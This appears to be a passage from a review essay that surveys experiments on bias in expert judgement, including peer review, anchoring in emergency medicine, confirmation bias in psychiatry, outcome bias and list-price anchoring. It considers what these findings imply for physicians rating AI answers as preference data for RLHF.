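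*Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, a more recent experiment, measured individual beliefs, which Mahoney had not done. One hundred people with a background in psychology each read one of two virtually identical abstracts, which presented the findings either as parapsychology or as neuroscience. Participants who read the neuroscience version rated the findings as stronger, more valid and more reliable. Among those who read the parapsychology version, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about transcendental beliefs and experiences rated the abstract more favorably.

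A psychologist might mark down the parapsychology abstract because the field has a poor record, a judgment that people with quite different personal beliefs could share. The correlation with the questionnaire is closer to self-agreement, because everyone in that group read the same words and their ratings still varied with their own outlook. It is only a correlation, though, and people who score high on such a questionnaire may be more generous readers in general.

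Expectations might influence experienced researchers less. In *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, researchers showed 623 biologists scatterplots of ambiguous relationships and changed only the labels. The biologists saw a stronger relationship when the labels named two things they would expect to go together. This effect was more common among inexperienced biologists and smaller among the most experienced.

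### A taste for positive results

Reviewers may also prefer studies that find something to studies that find nothing, whatever they believe about the topic. Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2010 and summarised in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, from EASE, an association of science editors. They wrote two versions of a report on a fabricated clinical trial, one in which the main comparison found a difference between treatments and one in which it found none. Two orthopaedics journals sent each of their reviewers one version, chosen at random, and 210 returned reviews.

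Emerson and colleagues found that 97.3% of reviewers who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version. The researchers had planted errors in both manuscripts, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. Reviewers also gave the positive version's methods a higher score, 8.24 against 7.53, although the methods sections were identical. These results resemble Mahoney's and come from about eight times as many reviewers as read his two versions with clear results.

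But Emerson and colleagues did not sort the reviewers by what they believed, so the trial does not show whether belief affected their judgments. A surgeon with no opinion on the treatment might still find a positive result more useful or more interesting to readers. This alternative explanation also applies to AI ratings. For the patient with headaches, the answer that blames the tablet gives a cause, while the correcting answer rules out the tablet and leaves the cause unknown. A physician who likes definite answers could choose the first without agreeing with the patient or anyone else. To isolate self-agreement, a researcher would need two equally definite answers with opposite conclusions, like the two versions with clear results in Mahoney's experiment.

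The size of this preference varies widely between studies. Discover magazine reports on a later experiment with reviewers for a 2015 conference and notes that earlier experiments had generally found larger effects. The group behind the conference was sympathetic to open science, so its reviewers may have been unusually willing to judge null results fairly. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* tracked real submitted manuscripts and found that, after adjusting for the studies' characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). In the orthopaedics trial, the odds of a favourable recommendation were about nine times as high for the positive version.

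Part of that contrast comes from the measure, because odds ratios grow quickly when nearly everyone says yes. Editors may also correct for their reviewers' bias. Researchers may submit only their better null results, which would help those papers in ways the adjustment missed. A bias in individual judgments can be weaker in the final decision when somebody weighs those judgments first. RLHF has no editor between the judgments and the reward model, which fits the choices it receives.

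### Is it rational to doubt unwelcome results?

Reviewers can reasonably defend marking down results they don't expect. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a physician who sees an impossible blood result suspects a laboratory mix-up.

An illustrative calculation shows how much suspicion this can justify. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and report the truth, and that the other 20% have a hidden flaw and come out either way at random. The reviewer is 90% sure of a hypothesis. Out of 1,000 studies of hypotheses like this one, the reviewer should expect the following:

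- Of the 800 sound studies, 720 agree with the reviewer and 80 disagree.
- Of the 200 flawed studies, 100 agree and 100 disagree.

So 820 studies agree, of which 100 (12%) are flawed, and 180 disagree, of which 100 (56%) are flawed. Even a reviewer with no bias against the studies that disagree should think each of them more likely than not to contain a flaw. The next table repeats the calculation for other degrees of confidence. Its last column shows how sure the reviewer should be of the hypothesis after reading one study that disagrees.

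| Reviewer's confidence | Chance of a flaw if the study agrees | Chance of a flaw if it disagrees | Confidence after one disagreeing study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | 15% | 29% | 21% |
| 90% | 12% | 56% | 50% |
| 99% | 11% | 93% | 92% |

Both of Koehler's main findings appear here even though the evaluators are rational. The gap between the two middle columns grows with the strength of the belief, as it did when he created weak and strong beliefs. A sceptic who is 90% sure that telepathy doesn't exist should distrust exactly the reports that a parapsychologist with the opposite belief would trust. Recruiting opposed camps therefore shows that belief affects ratings without showing that the effect is a mistake. Gerber and Green (1999) raise the same difficulty for political psychology in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, and build a formal model that covers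 both biased learning and learning by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

The defence applies to checking as well as to ratings. A reviewer who thinks one paper has a 56% chance of a flaw and another 12% can reasonably spend longer checking the first. Mahoney's referees may have done this when 10 of 14 caught the impossible group sizes.

But when reviewers concentrate their search in this way, the errors they miss tend to support their own views. Flawed studies come out at random, so half of them agree with the reviewer. If reviewers caught errors at the rates in Mahoney's experiment, they would miss 75% of the flawed studies with welcome results and 29% of those with unwelcome results. The missed errors would therefore favour the reviewers' view by more than two and a half to one. A similar pattern in preference data would teach a model the errors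 that support experts' existing views.

The defence also doesn't justify a lower mark for methods that the reviewer can read in full. A surprising result is a reason to suspect a problem that the manuscript leaves out, such as a coding slip or a broken instrument, but it isn't evidence about whether the control group, as described, was adequate. Whether Mahoney's referees made a mistake therefore depends partly on what they took "methodology" to mean. The results should have made no difference if they were grading the design on the page, but some difference was reasonable if they were guessing how well the researchers had carried it out. Mahoney thought that referees should judge the relevance of the question and the adequacy of the method, whatever the results.

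As the table's last column shows, a reviewer who starts out 90% sure of a hypothesis and reads one study that disagrees with it should drop to 50%. They can reasonably think the study is probably flawed, but they should also become much less sure of the hypothesis. A reviewer who dismisses the study and stays at 90% has not only used their belief to discount the evidence but also ignored the weight it still had.

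Lord and colleagues complained of a similar mistake in 1979 after an experiment that MacCoun describes at length. They gave 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters crime. Each side thought better of the study that suited it, whichever research method that study used. The researchers were prepared to forgive this. What they called the students' "sin" was to use the evidence to bolster the belief that had led them to judge it unevenly in the first place, since both sides came away reporting more extreme views. (Later studies cast some doubt on this last finding, and several found the shift only when people reported their own change of mind.)

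Bayes' rule also separates a reviewer's starting belief from the strength of new evidence. With the figures above, a disagreeing study has a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is false and a 10% chance if it is true, so it is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is false. That ratio doesn't depend on the reviewer's confidence, so a believer and a sceptic who accept the same assumptions about studies should agree on it, even if they reach different conclusions. MacCoun calls the starting belief "an open door to personal bias" that the theory permits, but argues that much of the experimental evidence points to bias in how people assess the strength of evidence, which the theory does not permit.

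Reviewers can also differ legitimately in how much proof they demand. If a reviewer thinks that accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, they should accept the claim only when it is at least 80% likely to be true. This threshold is the harm of a false acceptance divided by the combined harm of both errors, here 4/5. This is one way to defend sceptics who ask for stronger evidence of telepathy than of an ordinary effect. Williams objects in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?* that the practice leaves the required standard unclear, and that inconsistent standards may harm the integrity of science. Even if Williams is wrong, a demanding standard can justify a different verdict on the claim but not a lower rating of the methods.

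For AI training, the purpose of the ratings may matter more than whether each expert is rational. An editor who consults three reviewers wants to know what each found in the manuscript. If all three mark the paper down because of the same prior belief, the editor will mistake that one belief for three separate objections. Likewise, even if physicians with the same training all reason impeccably, a reward model trained on their ratings would learn their shared opinion more firmly than the evidence warrants.

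### Sticking to a first score

A reviewer with no prior opinion may still anchor on something seen early, including their own first impression. Many conferences let reviewers change their scores after authors reply to the reviews, but authors often complain that the scores barely change. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial to test whether anchoring is the reason.

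They recruited 108 researchers with recent publications in computer science or a related field, all but seven of them PhD students. Each reviewed the same fake paper during a half-hour video call, supposedly for a study of animated figures in papers. The control group saw an animated chart in which the paper's method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw the chart stuck on its first frame, where the score reached only 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the working chart and could revise their reviews. The apparent fault was in the web page, so reviewers had no reason to hold the first version against the paper's authors.

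| Score | First score, broken chart | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

"Evaluation" here means how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions, the quality the chart affected most directly. If reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores would have stayed below those of the control group, which never saw the broken chart. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of this on either measure. The reviewers' average overall score ended up close to the control group's, although only 28% of them changed their score. Reviewers who leave a score alone may think the correction doesn't matter much.

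The researchers acknowledge that the trial may have had too few participants to detect anchoring. They had chosen the sample size using data from a real conference, but scores in the experiment varied more than they expected. Their measure of effect is the chance that a random control score is higher than a random revised score, with ties counting as half. No anchoring would give 0.50. Complete anchoring, with reviewers revising nothing, would have given 0.59 for the overall score and 0.64 for evaluation. The estimate for the overall score was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.61. This includes 0.59, so the trial could not reliably have distinguished complete anchoring from none on the overall score. For evaluation, the estimate was 0.49 and the interval ran from 0.38 to 0.59, so complete anchoring is unlikely, although partial anchoring remains possible.

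An exploratory comparison suggests that future work could look at less confident reviewers. After revision, the 41 reviewers in each group who felt fairly confident had the same average score, 6.00. Among the 13 in each group who felt less confident, revised scores averaged 5.62, against 6.15 for the controls, but with so few people the difference could well be noise. The experiment also left out some pressures of a real conference, where colleagues can see a reviewer back down. A physician who rates answers alone on a screen probably feels less of that pressure, so in this respect the trial may resemble AI rating more than peer review.

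### Rejection labels, other people's scores and famous names

Other people's verdicts have a clearer effect on reviewers. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether reviewers judge a paper more harshly when they know that another conference has rejected it. Students, mostly from leading American universities, competed for places as reviewers at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, by each reviewing one of 19 unpublished papers. About half of them, chosen at random, read in a short checklist on the first page that the NeurIPS conference had rejected the paper the year before; the others' checklist did not mention this.

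Among the 133 reviewers analysed, those who saw the rejection notice gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Ratings of quality had the largest relative drop, and the drop in originality was not statistically significant. The reviewers' confidence in their scores did not change. The effect is modest, but small differences in score can greatly affect a paper's chance of acceptance at competitive conferences. Stelmakh and colleagues cite data from ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 on a four-point scale were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33.

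The participants were mostly novices, and the researchers warn against extending the result to senior reviewers. However, ICML recruited 52 of the participants based on their written reviews, and the conference's area chairs, who supervise reviewers, later rated these recruits' work slightly above that of the general pool.

Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that the notice of a previous rejection may have anchored the novice reviewers, or that the novices deferred to what they took to be the decision of more experienced people. Such deference could be rational, since a previous rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak. But the new conference asked for a fresh opinion. If reviewers lower their scores because of the old verdict, an unlucky rejection makes the next one more likely, and the second can then look like independent confirmation of the first. The same could happen on a rating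 platform that shows a physician another rater's choice.

Senior experts also move towards other people's scores. In an experiment that Teplitskiy and colleagues reported in 2019, described by Stelmakh and colleagues, medical-school faculty scored grant applications and then saw scores supposedly given by other reviewers. A computer had randomly set these above or below the reviewer's own. Of about 185 reviewers, 47% changed their scores, and all but one of them moved towards the invented scores. Grant panels usually try to reach a consensus, so some reviewers may have changed their scores to cooperate, without changing their opinion of the application. However, Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial at ICML that found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions, where people have to give reasons as well as scores.

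The largest effect of a label comes from an author's name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. The journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. In the cleanest comparison, which covers 313 of those reports, reviewers saw no author's name until they had agreed to review. The manuscript they then received named Smith, Inoua or no one as the author.

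| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| No name | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues consider favouritism unlikely, because few of the reviewers could have known Smith personally and the paper's authors never learned who the reviewers were. They think reviewers assumed that a famous economist's paper must be good and let this assumption influence their other judgements, which psychologists call a halo effect.

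An author's name has no effect on how well the data support the conclusions, which the reviewers could check in the paper itself. The name can still be evidence of quality, since a Nobel laureate's papers may well be better on average than a beginner's. The reviewers may have anchored on Smith's name and adjusted too little as they read, or they may have relied on his reputation instead of checking the paper. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Either effect would bias physicians' ratings if the rating screen showed which company's model had written each answer.

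Huber and colleagues found that neither reviewers' citation counts nor the length of their careers changed how they assessed the paper or how much the author's name affected them. In the scatterplot study, by contrast, the most experienced biologists relied less on their expectations. One possible reason for the difference is that biologists who misread a graph often discover the mistake when they collect more data, whereas a reviewer who overrates a famous author's paper may never find out.

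## Clinical evidence: case experiments and hospital records

Unlike peer reviewers, who rarely learn whether they judged a paper correctly, physicians sometimes learn whether a diagnosis was right, because patients with a missed illness often come back and their hospital records then show what the first doctor overlooked. Researchers have used such records and experiments on written cases to study how physicians respond when someone gives them an explanation at the start. The physicians in these studies diagnose patients or grade other doctors' care, so the evidence applies to AI ratings only by analogy.

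### A triage note that names a cause

Heart failure and pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs, both cause shortness of breath. A patient can have both, so an emergency physician who sees a breathless patient with heart failure has to decide whether to look for a clot as well.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to 104 American veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients were short of breath and had already been diagnosed with heart failure. Before the physician sees a patient, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit, based on what the patient reports. This note named heart failure in 4.1% of visits, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure), and mentioned breathlessness but not heart failure in the rest. The figures below are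 adjusted for differences between the patients.

| | Note names heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time to that test, if done | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | 15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Had a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
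| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

The last row suggests that patients with "CHF" in the note were not tested less because they had fewer clots. Clots turned up within 30 days about equally often in both groups, but physicians found about one in five of them during the visit when the note left out heart failure, and about one in fifteen when the note mentioned it. The confidence interval allows for a clot rate up to a fifth lower in patients with the heart-failure note, but that would not fully explain why testing was a third lower.

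The evidence for less testing is much stronger than the evidence for late diagnosis. Only about 4,400 visits had a note naming heart failure. Before adjustment, physicians diagnosed a clot during 0.05% of them, or about two visits, compared with about eleven expected at the rate in the other visits. The 30-day measure also counts any clot found later as already present at the visit. Some may have formed afterwards, particularly in patients bedridden by severe heart failure, and patients with the note tended to have worse heart failure.

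Ly and colleagues compared each physician's patients with other patients of the same physician. If the nurses at one hospital wrote detailed notes and the physicians there happened to order few scans, notes naming heart failure would be associated with fewer scans across the country, even if no physician read them. Comparing patients of the same physician removes this problem, along with any other stable difference between cautious and relaxed doctors.

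One physician's own patients can still differ from one another. Those with heart failure in the note had fewer risk factors for a clot, such as a previous clot or recent cancer. The researchers adjusted for the factors in the records, and a smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results. But the records did not capture everything a physician would see, such as swelling in both legs, or a nurse might know, such as a history of repeated flare-ups. The 30-day result is evidence that testing these patients less was a mistake, but it doesn't establish that the note caused the mistake, because a physician might have been reacting to swollen legs.

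Ly and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which they call patient cueing, and could not exclude it. A patient who tells the nurse that their heart failure is getting worse will probably tell the physician the same thing. The physician may then be following the patient's account rather than the note that records it. This explanation would be more interesting for AI training, because a patient who names the cause of their own symptoms is like a user who states a premise in a prompt.

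These physicians also had little chance to learn from experience that the note was a poor guide to clots. Across all 104 hospitals, about 44 visits in eight years involved both a clot and a note naming heart failure, so most physicians would never have seen such a case.

### Experiments that assign the label at random

Random assignment controls for hidden differences between patients. In *How prior spectacle prescriptions shape diagnostic behavior*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent standardised patients, people trained to present the same complaint each time, to opticians' practices in Shaanxi province in western China. The patients brought no earlier prescription, a correct one or an incorrect one, and the researchers compared each new prescription with one from an expert ophthalmologist. Optometrists who saw an earlier prescription did fewer of the key tests and spent less time on the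 examination. Their prescriptions were also less accurate, especially when the earlier one was wrong.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. But skipping tests also saves work, and an optometrist who copies a prescription to finish sooner may not have tried to adjust it at all. They add that the effect may be strongest in health systems without firm rules for examinations.

A label in the patient's medical history can have a similar effect on doctors. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues gave Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners a written case of abdominal pain and asked whether they would order an ultrasound to rule out appendicitis. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, read a history that included a functional disorder, a category that covers conditions such as irritable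 bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Of these doctors, 75% said they would order the scan, compared with 94% of the others.

Some doctors evidently ordered fewer scans for patients with disorders such as irritable bowel syndrome without believing that these patients had a lower risk of appendicitis. The researchers asked the doctors whether they thought the risk was lower, and adjusting for the answers did not remove the difference in scans ordered. A doctor could defend ordering fewer scans, because irritable bowel syndrome offers another explanation for the pain and so makes appendicitis somewhat less likely.

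### When the patient suggests the diagnosis

The closest clinical parallel to a user's stated premise is an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez, Rubio Moraga and Bermejo Velasco, published in a Spanish public-health journal in 2025. They tested whether a patient's suggestion of a serious illness influences the physician's diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez (2026) report in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that the suggestion had a significant influence, with a regression coefficient of 1.396 (p = 0.016).

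If that number comes from a logistic regression, the usual method when the outcome is a choice of diagnosis, the patient's suggestion multiplied the odds of the physician choosing that diagnosis by about four. The p-value would then imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 12.6, so the effect could be small or very large. The direction of the effect matters most, because the patient's suggestion swayed physicians who had the training to reject it.

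Other experiments have found weaker effects from early suggestions. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians worked through one case of chest pain and one of breathlessness, and received diagnostic suggestions for one of the two. They dropped their initial diagnosis 50% of the time with suggestions and 46.9% of the time without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The physicians often revised their first impressions whether or not they had received suggestions.

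*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to steer doctors in specialist training towards particular wrong diagnoses. In a few cases, including tuberculosis and hypoglycaemia, the residents gave the intended wrong answer more often after the biasing information, but the increases were not significant.

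Failures like this make it unwise to rely on a general figure for how often physicians are biased. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, reviewed 20 studies covering 6,810 physicians. Every study found at least one bias or personality trait that affected decisions, probably in part because positive results are more likely to be published. The reviewers rated 12 of the studies as low in quality. In the three studies that measured the most biases, the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. The studies can hardly have been measuring the same thing if their results differed this much.

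### How psychiatrists search after a first diagnosis

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, studied what doctors choose to read once they have an opinion. They gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 fourth-year medical students a short description of a 65-year-old man who had overdosed on sleeping pills and said he was often sad. Each participant made a preliminary diagnosis of either severe depression or Alzheimer's disease. The correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease, but the researchers had written the case to suggest depression, which 97% of the psychiatrists and 95% of the students chose.

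Participants then saw one-sentence summaries of 12 further pieces of information, six supporting each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text of as many as they liked. The summaries were equally persuasive for both diagnoses, but anyone who read enough of the full texts would find strong evidence for Alzheimer's disease and only weak evidence for depression.

Mendel and colleagues called a search confirmatory if the participant asked for at least one more item supporting their preliminary diagnosis than opposing it.

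| Search by psychiatrists | Number | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | 10 (13%) | 70% |
| Balanced | 32 (43%) | 47% |
| Disconfirmatory | 33 (44%) | 27% |

Among the students, 25% searched in a confirmatory way and 31% in a disconfirmatory way. In an analysis of both groups together, adjusted for factors such as experience, the odds of a correct final diagnosis were 7.3 times as high for people who searched in a disconfirmatory way as for those who searched in a confirmatory way (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 21.2).

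The paper's data support a more favourable view of psychiatrists than its subtitle, "why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses". If the psychiatrists had picked summaries regardless of which diagnosis these supported, confirmatory and disconfirmatory searches would have been about equally common, but disconfirmatory searches outnumbered confirmatory ones by more than three to one. On average, the psychiatrists asked for 4.6 items against their own diagnosis and 3.8 in favour of it. A single extra item in favour was enough for a search to count as confirmatory, so some of the ten may have been classed that way by chance.

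Of the 31 psychiatrists who ended with the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had searched in a confirmatory way, so biased searching doesn't explain most of the errors. The other 24 had asked for at least as much evidence against depression as for it, and still chose depression. Some had probably read too little, because participants who asked for six items or fewer were right less often. Others may have read the evidence for Alzheimer's disease but given it too little weight, which is also a form of confirmation bias but can't be detected by counting requests.

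The link between search and accuracy may not be causal. Participants chose what to read, and a psychiatrist who already doubted the depression diagnosis would have been more likely both to look for contrary evidence and to change their mind. The design also favored looking for contrary evidence, since nearly everyone began with the wrong answer. Mendel and colleagues point out that a doctor who starts with the right diagnosis could abandon it after searching only for contrary evidence.

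Less experienced psychiatrists leaned more towards confirming evidence (the correlation with years of experience was −0.30), but psychiatrists as a group did no better than the students. The correct diagnosis was reached by 59% of psychiatrists and 64% of students. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, ranging from medical students to practising physicians, medical scenarios that contained an earlier assessment. The participants anchored on that assessment, and the size of the effect did not vary significantly with their level of training.

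### Why these experiments rarely separate the two biases

A physician who sticks with the patient's theory after reading evidence against it could be anchoring on the theory or showing confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez argue that experiments like the Spanish one usually can't distinguish between the two. They point out that even meaningless early information, such as a random number, can cause anchoring, whereas confirmation bias requires a hypothesis. A patient's suggestion is both early information and a hypothesis, so it could cause either bias.

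An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the patient's message has led a physician to think there is a 50% chance that the tablet is causing the headaches. The physician then reads another fact that should change the odds by a factor of ten. A physician who anchors changes them by a factor of only four, whether the fact supports or opposes the tablet theory. A physician with confirmation bias changes them by the full factor of ten if the fact supports the theory, but by a factor of only four if it opposes it.

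| The further fact | Correct estimate | With anchoring | With confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts against the tablet | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Counts towards the tablet | 91% | 80% | 91% |

Anchoring and confirmation bias predict the same result when a physician receives a wrong suggestion and then evidence against it, which is the only situation most experiments test. A case in which the later evidence supports the suggestion would distinguish the two biases. An anchored physician would remain too cautious, while one with confirmation bias would accept the evidence in full or even give it too much weight.

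Martínez and Martínez propose a different solution, a 2 × 2 design that varies the cue's content and timing. Some physicians would receive a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others would hear the patient suggest a diagnosis. Before receiving the cue, half the physicians in each group would write down the diagnoses they were considering. The other half would do so afterwards. A separate control group would receive no cue.

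If the neutral cue shifted physicians' judgments, anchoring would be the natural explanation, since the number 47 doesn't favour any disease. Comparing the timings of the patient's suggestion would show whether it affects physicians differently when they already have their own hypotheses. Having physicians write down these hypotheses first would also supply a baseline. Martínez and Martínez point out that the Spanish experiment lacked one, because nobody recorded what the physicians suspected before they heard the patient's idea. The large preference datasets also lack this baseline.

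The neutral half of the design has a weakness. An arbitrary number can shift a numerical estimate, but "47th patient" doesn't obviously suggest any particular diagnosis. If the neutral cue had no effect, that might only show that meaningless cues don't influence the choice of a disease, and physicians could still anchor on meaningful ones. Asking for a percentage instead of a diagnosis would produce an estimate that the number could shift.

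Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording the steps that lead to a diagnosis. A physician who orders only tests that could support the patient's theory is showing confirmation bias, whatever the final diagnosis. Ly and colleagues' data slightly resemble this pattern, because physicians who read "CHF" ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for clots. One would expect this from a physician pursuing a hypothesis, but Ly and colleagues call it anchoring, and a physician anchored on heart failure might order the same tests.

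*Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* describes an attempt to measure each bias separately, using the logged behaviour of pathologists at several levels of training as they diagnosed skin biopsies on a computer. By the researchers' definitions, anchoring occurred in 10.7% of the cases that ended in a wrong diagnosis and confirmation bias in 0.7%, but the difference depends on what the software counted as an instance of each. The researchers also called the same mental shortcut a "bias" when the diagnosis was wrong and a "heuristic" when it was right.

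Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 cases, some with a distracting finding at the beginning or end that suggested the wrong disease. Students who spent less time on a case because of the distraction had probably stopped thinking too soon (premature closure), while those who spent more had probably been weighing rival diagnoses. The researchers favour premature closure. The residents in the failed attempt at steering fit this explanation less well, since those who gave the intended wrong diagnosis took as long, on average, as those who gave the correct one (115 seconds). Even a clear result on timing would not show which bias was responsible, because a physician can stop too soon either by adjusting too little or by losing interest in contrary evidence.

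Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias matters because they may need different remedies. Martínez and Martínez suggest that guided reflection suits confirmation bias, while a simple delay may be enough for anchoring.

### Grading a colleague's care

Rating an AI answer is closer to grading another doctor's work than to diagnosing a patient. The Dutch experiment by Plaum and colleagues also tested this kind of grading. Its 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, read four cases that described a patient and the care the patient received, and graded the care from poor to outstanding. All the doctors read the same description of the care, but a computer chose at random whether each was also told that the patient had done well, told that the patient had done badly, or told nothing about the outcome. The table gives the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate.

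| Case, with the care's intended quality | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal case, learning that the patient's appendix had perforated roughly halved the share of doctors who approved of the care. In the chest-pain case, learning that the patient had done well tripled the share who approved of poor care. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, knowing the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome in this case was so rare that every doctor recognised it as bad luck. An earlier American survey of 587 physicians found much the same pattern, including the exception for the headache. Years of experience made no difference in either study.

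Part of the effect came from the doctors' estimates of the risk. Those who knew about the perforated appendix estimated that a patient like this had a 32% chance of a bad outcome, compared with 15% among those who didn't know. If the risk had been 32%, the care would have been less adequate. But one patient's bad outcome is weak evidence about the risk that all such patients face, and the doctor in the case had to act without knowing the outcome.

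This is outcome bias, which differs from self-agreement because the doctors got the information from the researchers rather than bringing it with them. Mahoney's referees similarly gave identical methods lower marks when the results were unwelcome.

Physicians who rate AI answers could make the same mistake if the developer shows them the patient's final diagnosis. An answer that sensibly recommends a painkiller and a review in two weeks for headaches will look negligent if the physician knows the patient had a brain tumour, even if it was the right advice for the thousands of people who could have written the same message. Training on such ratings would push the model towards alarming everyone. A physician who hasn't been shown the diagnosis but feels confident of it might grade the same way, biased by their own belief.

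### From diagnosing a patient to rating an answer

The physician who compares two answers about the headaches and the emergency physician who reads "SOB/CHF" both start from an account that already contains an explanation, and both have to notice the details that don't fit it. They can't safely ignore the explanation, because patients are often right about what is wrong with them.

In the studies of emergency physicians and optometrists, early information did much of its harm by leading the professionals to check less. Raters can't order tests, and their nearest equivalent is to reread the patient's message or look up a drug's side effects. A developer who recorded how often raters did this could see whether a plausible premise made them check less.

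The rater also has help that the diagnosing physician lacks. Mendel's psychiatrists had to ask for the evidence against depression, whereas the rater can read the dates in the answer that corrects the patient. Confirmation bias in searching for evidence should therefore matter less in rating, though bias in weighing it could be just as strong. When both answers accept the patient's premise, the rater loses this help and depends on their own vigilance as much as the emergency physician does.

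Repeated exposure to bad suggestions may not make raters more vigilant. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, two groups of 19 residents evaluated suggested diagnoses, with one group receiving the correct suggestions first and the other the incorrect ones first. The earlier suggestions had no detectable effect on how readily residents accepted later ones, though an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

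Error rates from diagnosis can't be applied directly to preference data, because a reward model learns from the difference between two answers. An emergency physician who gives heart failure too much credit makes a worse decision about that patient, but a rater who gives the tablet theory too much credit harms the training data only if this changes which answer they prefer. A mildly anchored physician may still choose the correcting answer if it is much better written, while the same anchoring could decide the choice if the two answers are otherwise equal.

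Raters also differ from clinicians in commitment and responsibility. Mendel's participants had named a diagnosis before they searched for more information, and if an emergency physician misses a clot, the patient may die. A rater has usually written nothing down before reading the answers and has little to lose by being wrong. Raters therefore have less reason to defend a first impression, but also less reason to spend extra time checking the dates.

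## Comparisons of experts with lay people and of experts with opposed views

A physician who gives too much weight to a patient's theory may still give it less weight than a crowdworker would. A developer choosing between the two needs to know how large any difference is, but most of the clinical experiments had no untrained group. Researchers studying other professions have given experts and lay people the same task, or compared experts who disagree with each other. None of these tasks involved rating AI answers, so this evidence also applies only by analogy.

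### List prices and loaded dice

Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, compared estate agents with students. In their first experiment, 21 agents and 48 business students toured a house in Tucson, Arizona, and received a packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the list price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900.

Agents who saw the lowest list price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw the highest valued it at $75,190. The difference between these valuations was 41% of the difference between the two list prices. Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index, which would be 0% if the list price had no effect and 100% if valuations moved as much as the list price did. The students' index was 48%, but with so few agents, the seven-point gap is no evidence that agents were better at resisting the influence of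 the list price. For a second, more expensive house, the agents' average valuation rose from about $114,000 to about $129,000 as the list price rose from $119,900 to $149,900, an index of just under 50%.

The agents and students differed more in what they admitted. Only about one agent in ten named the list price among the three main things they had considered, while students were more willing to say that it had influenced them. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a more recent test, in which professional agents had an anchoring index of 67%.

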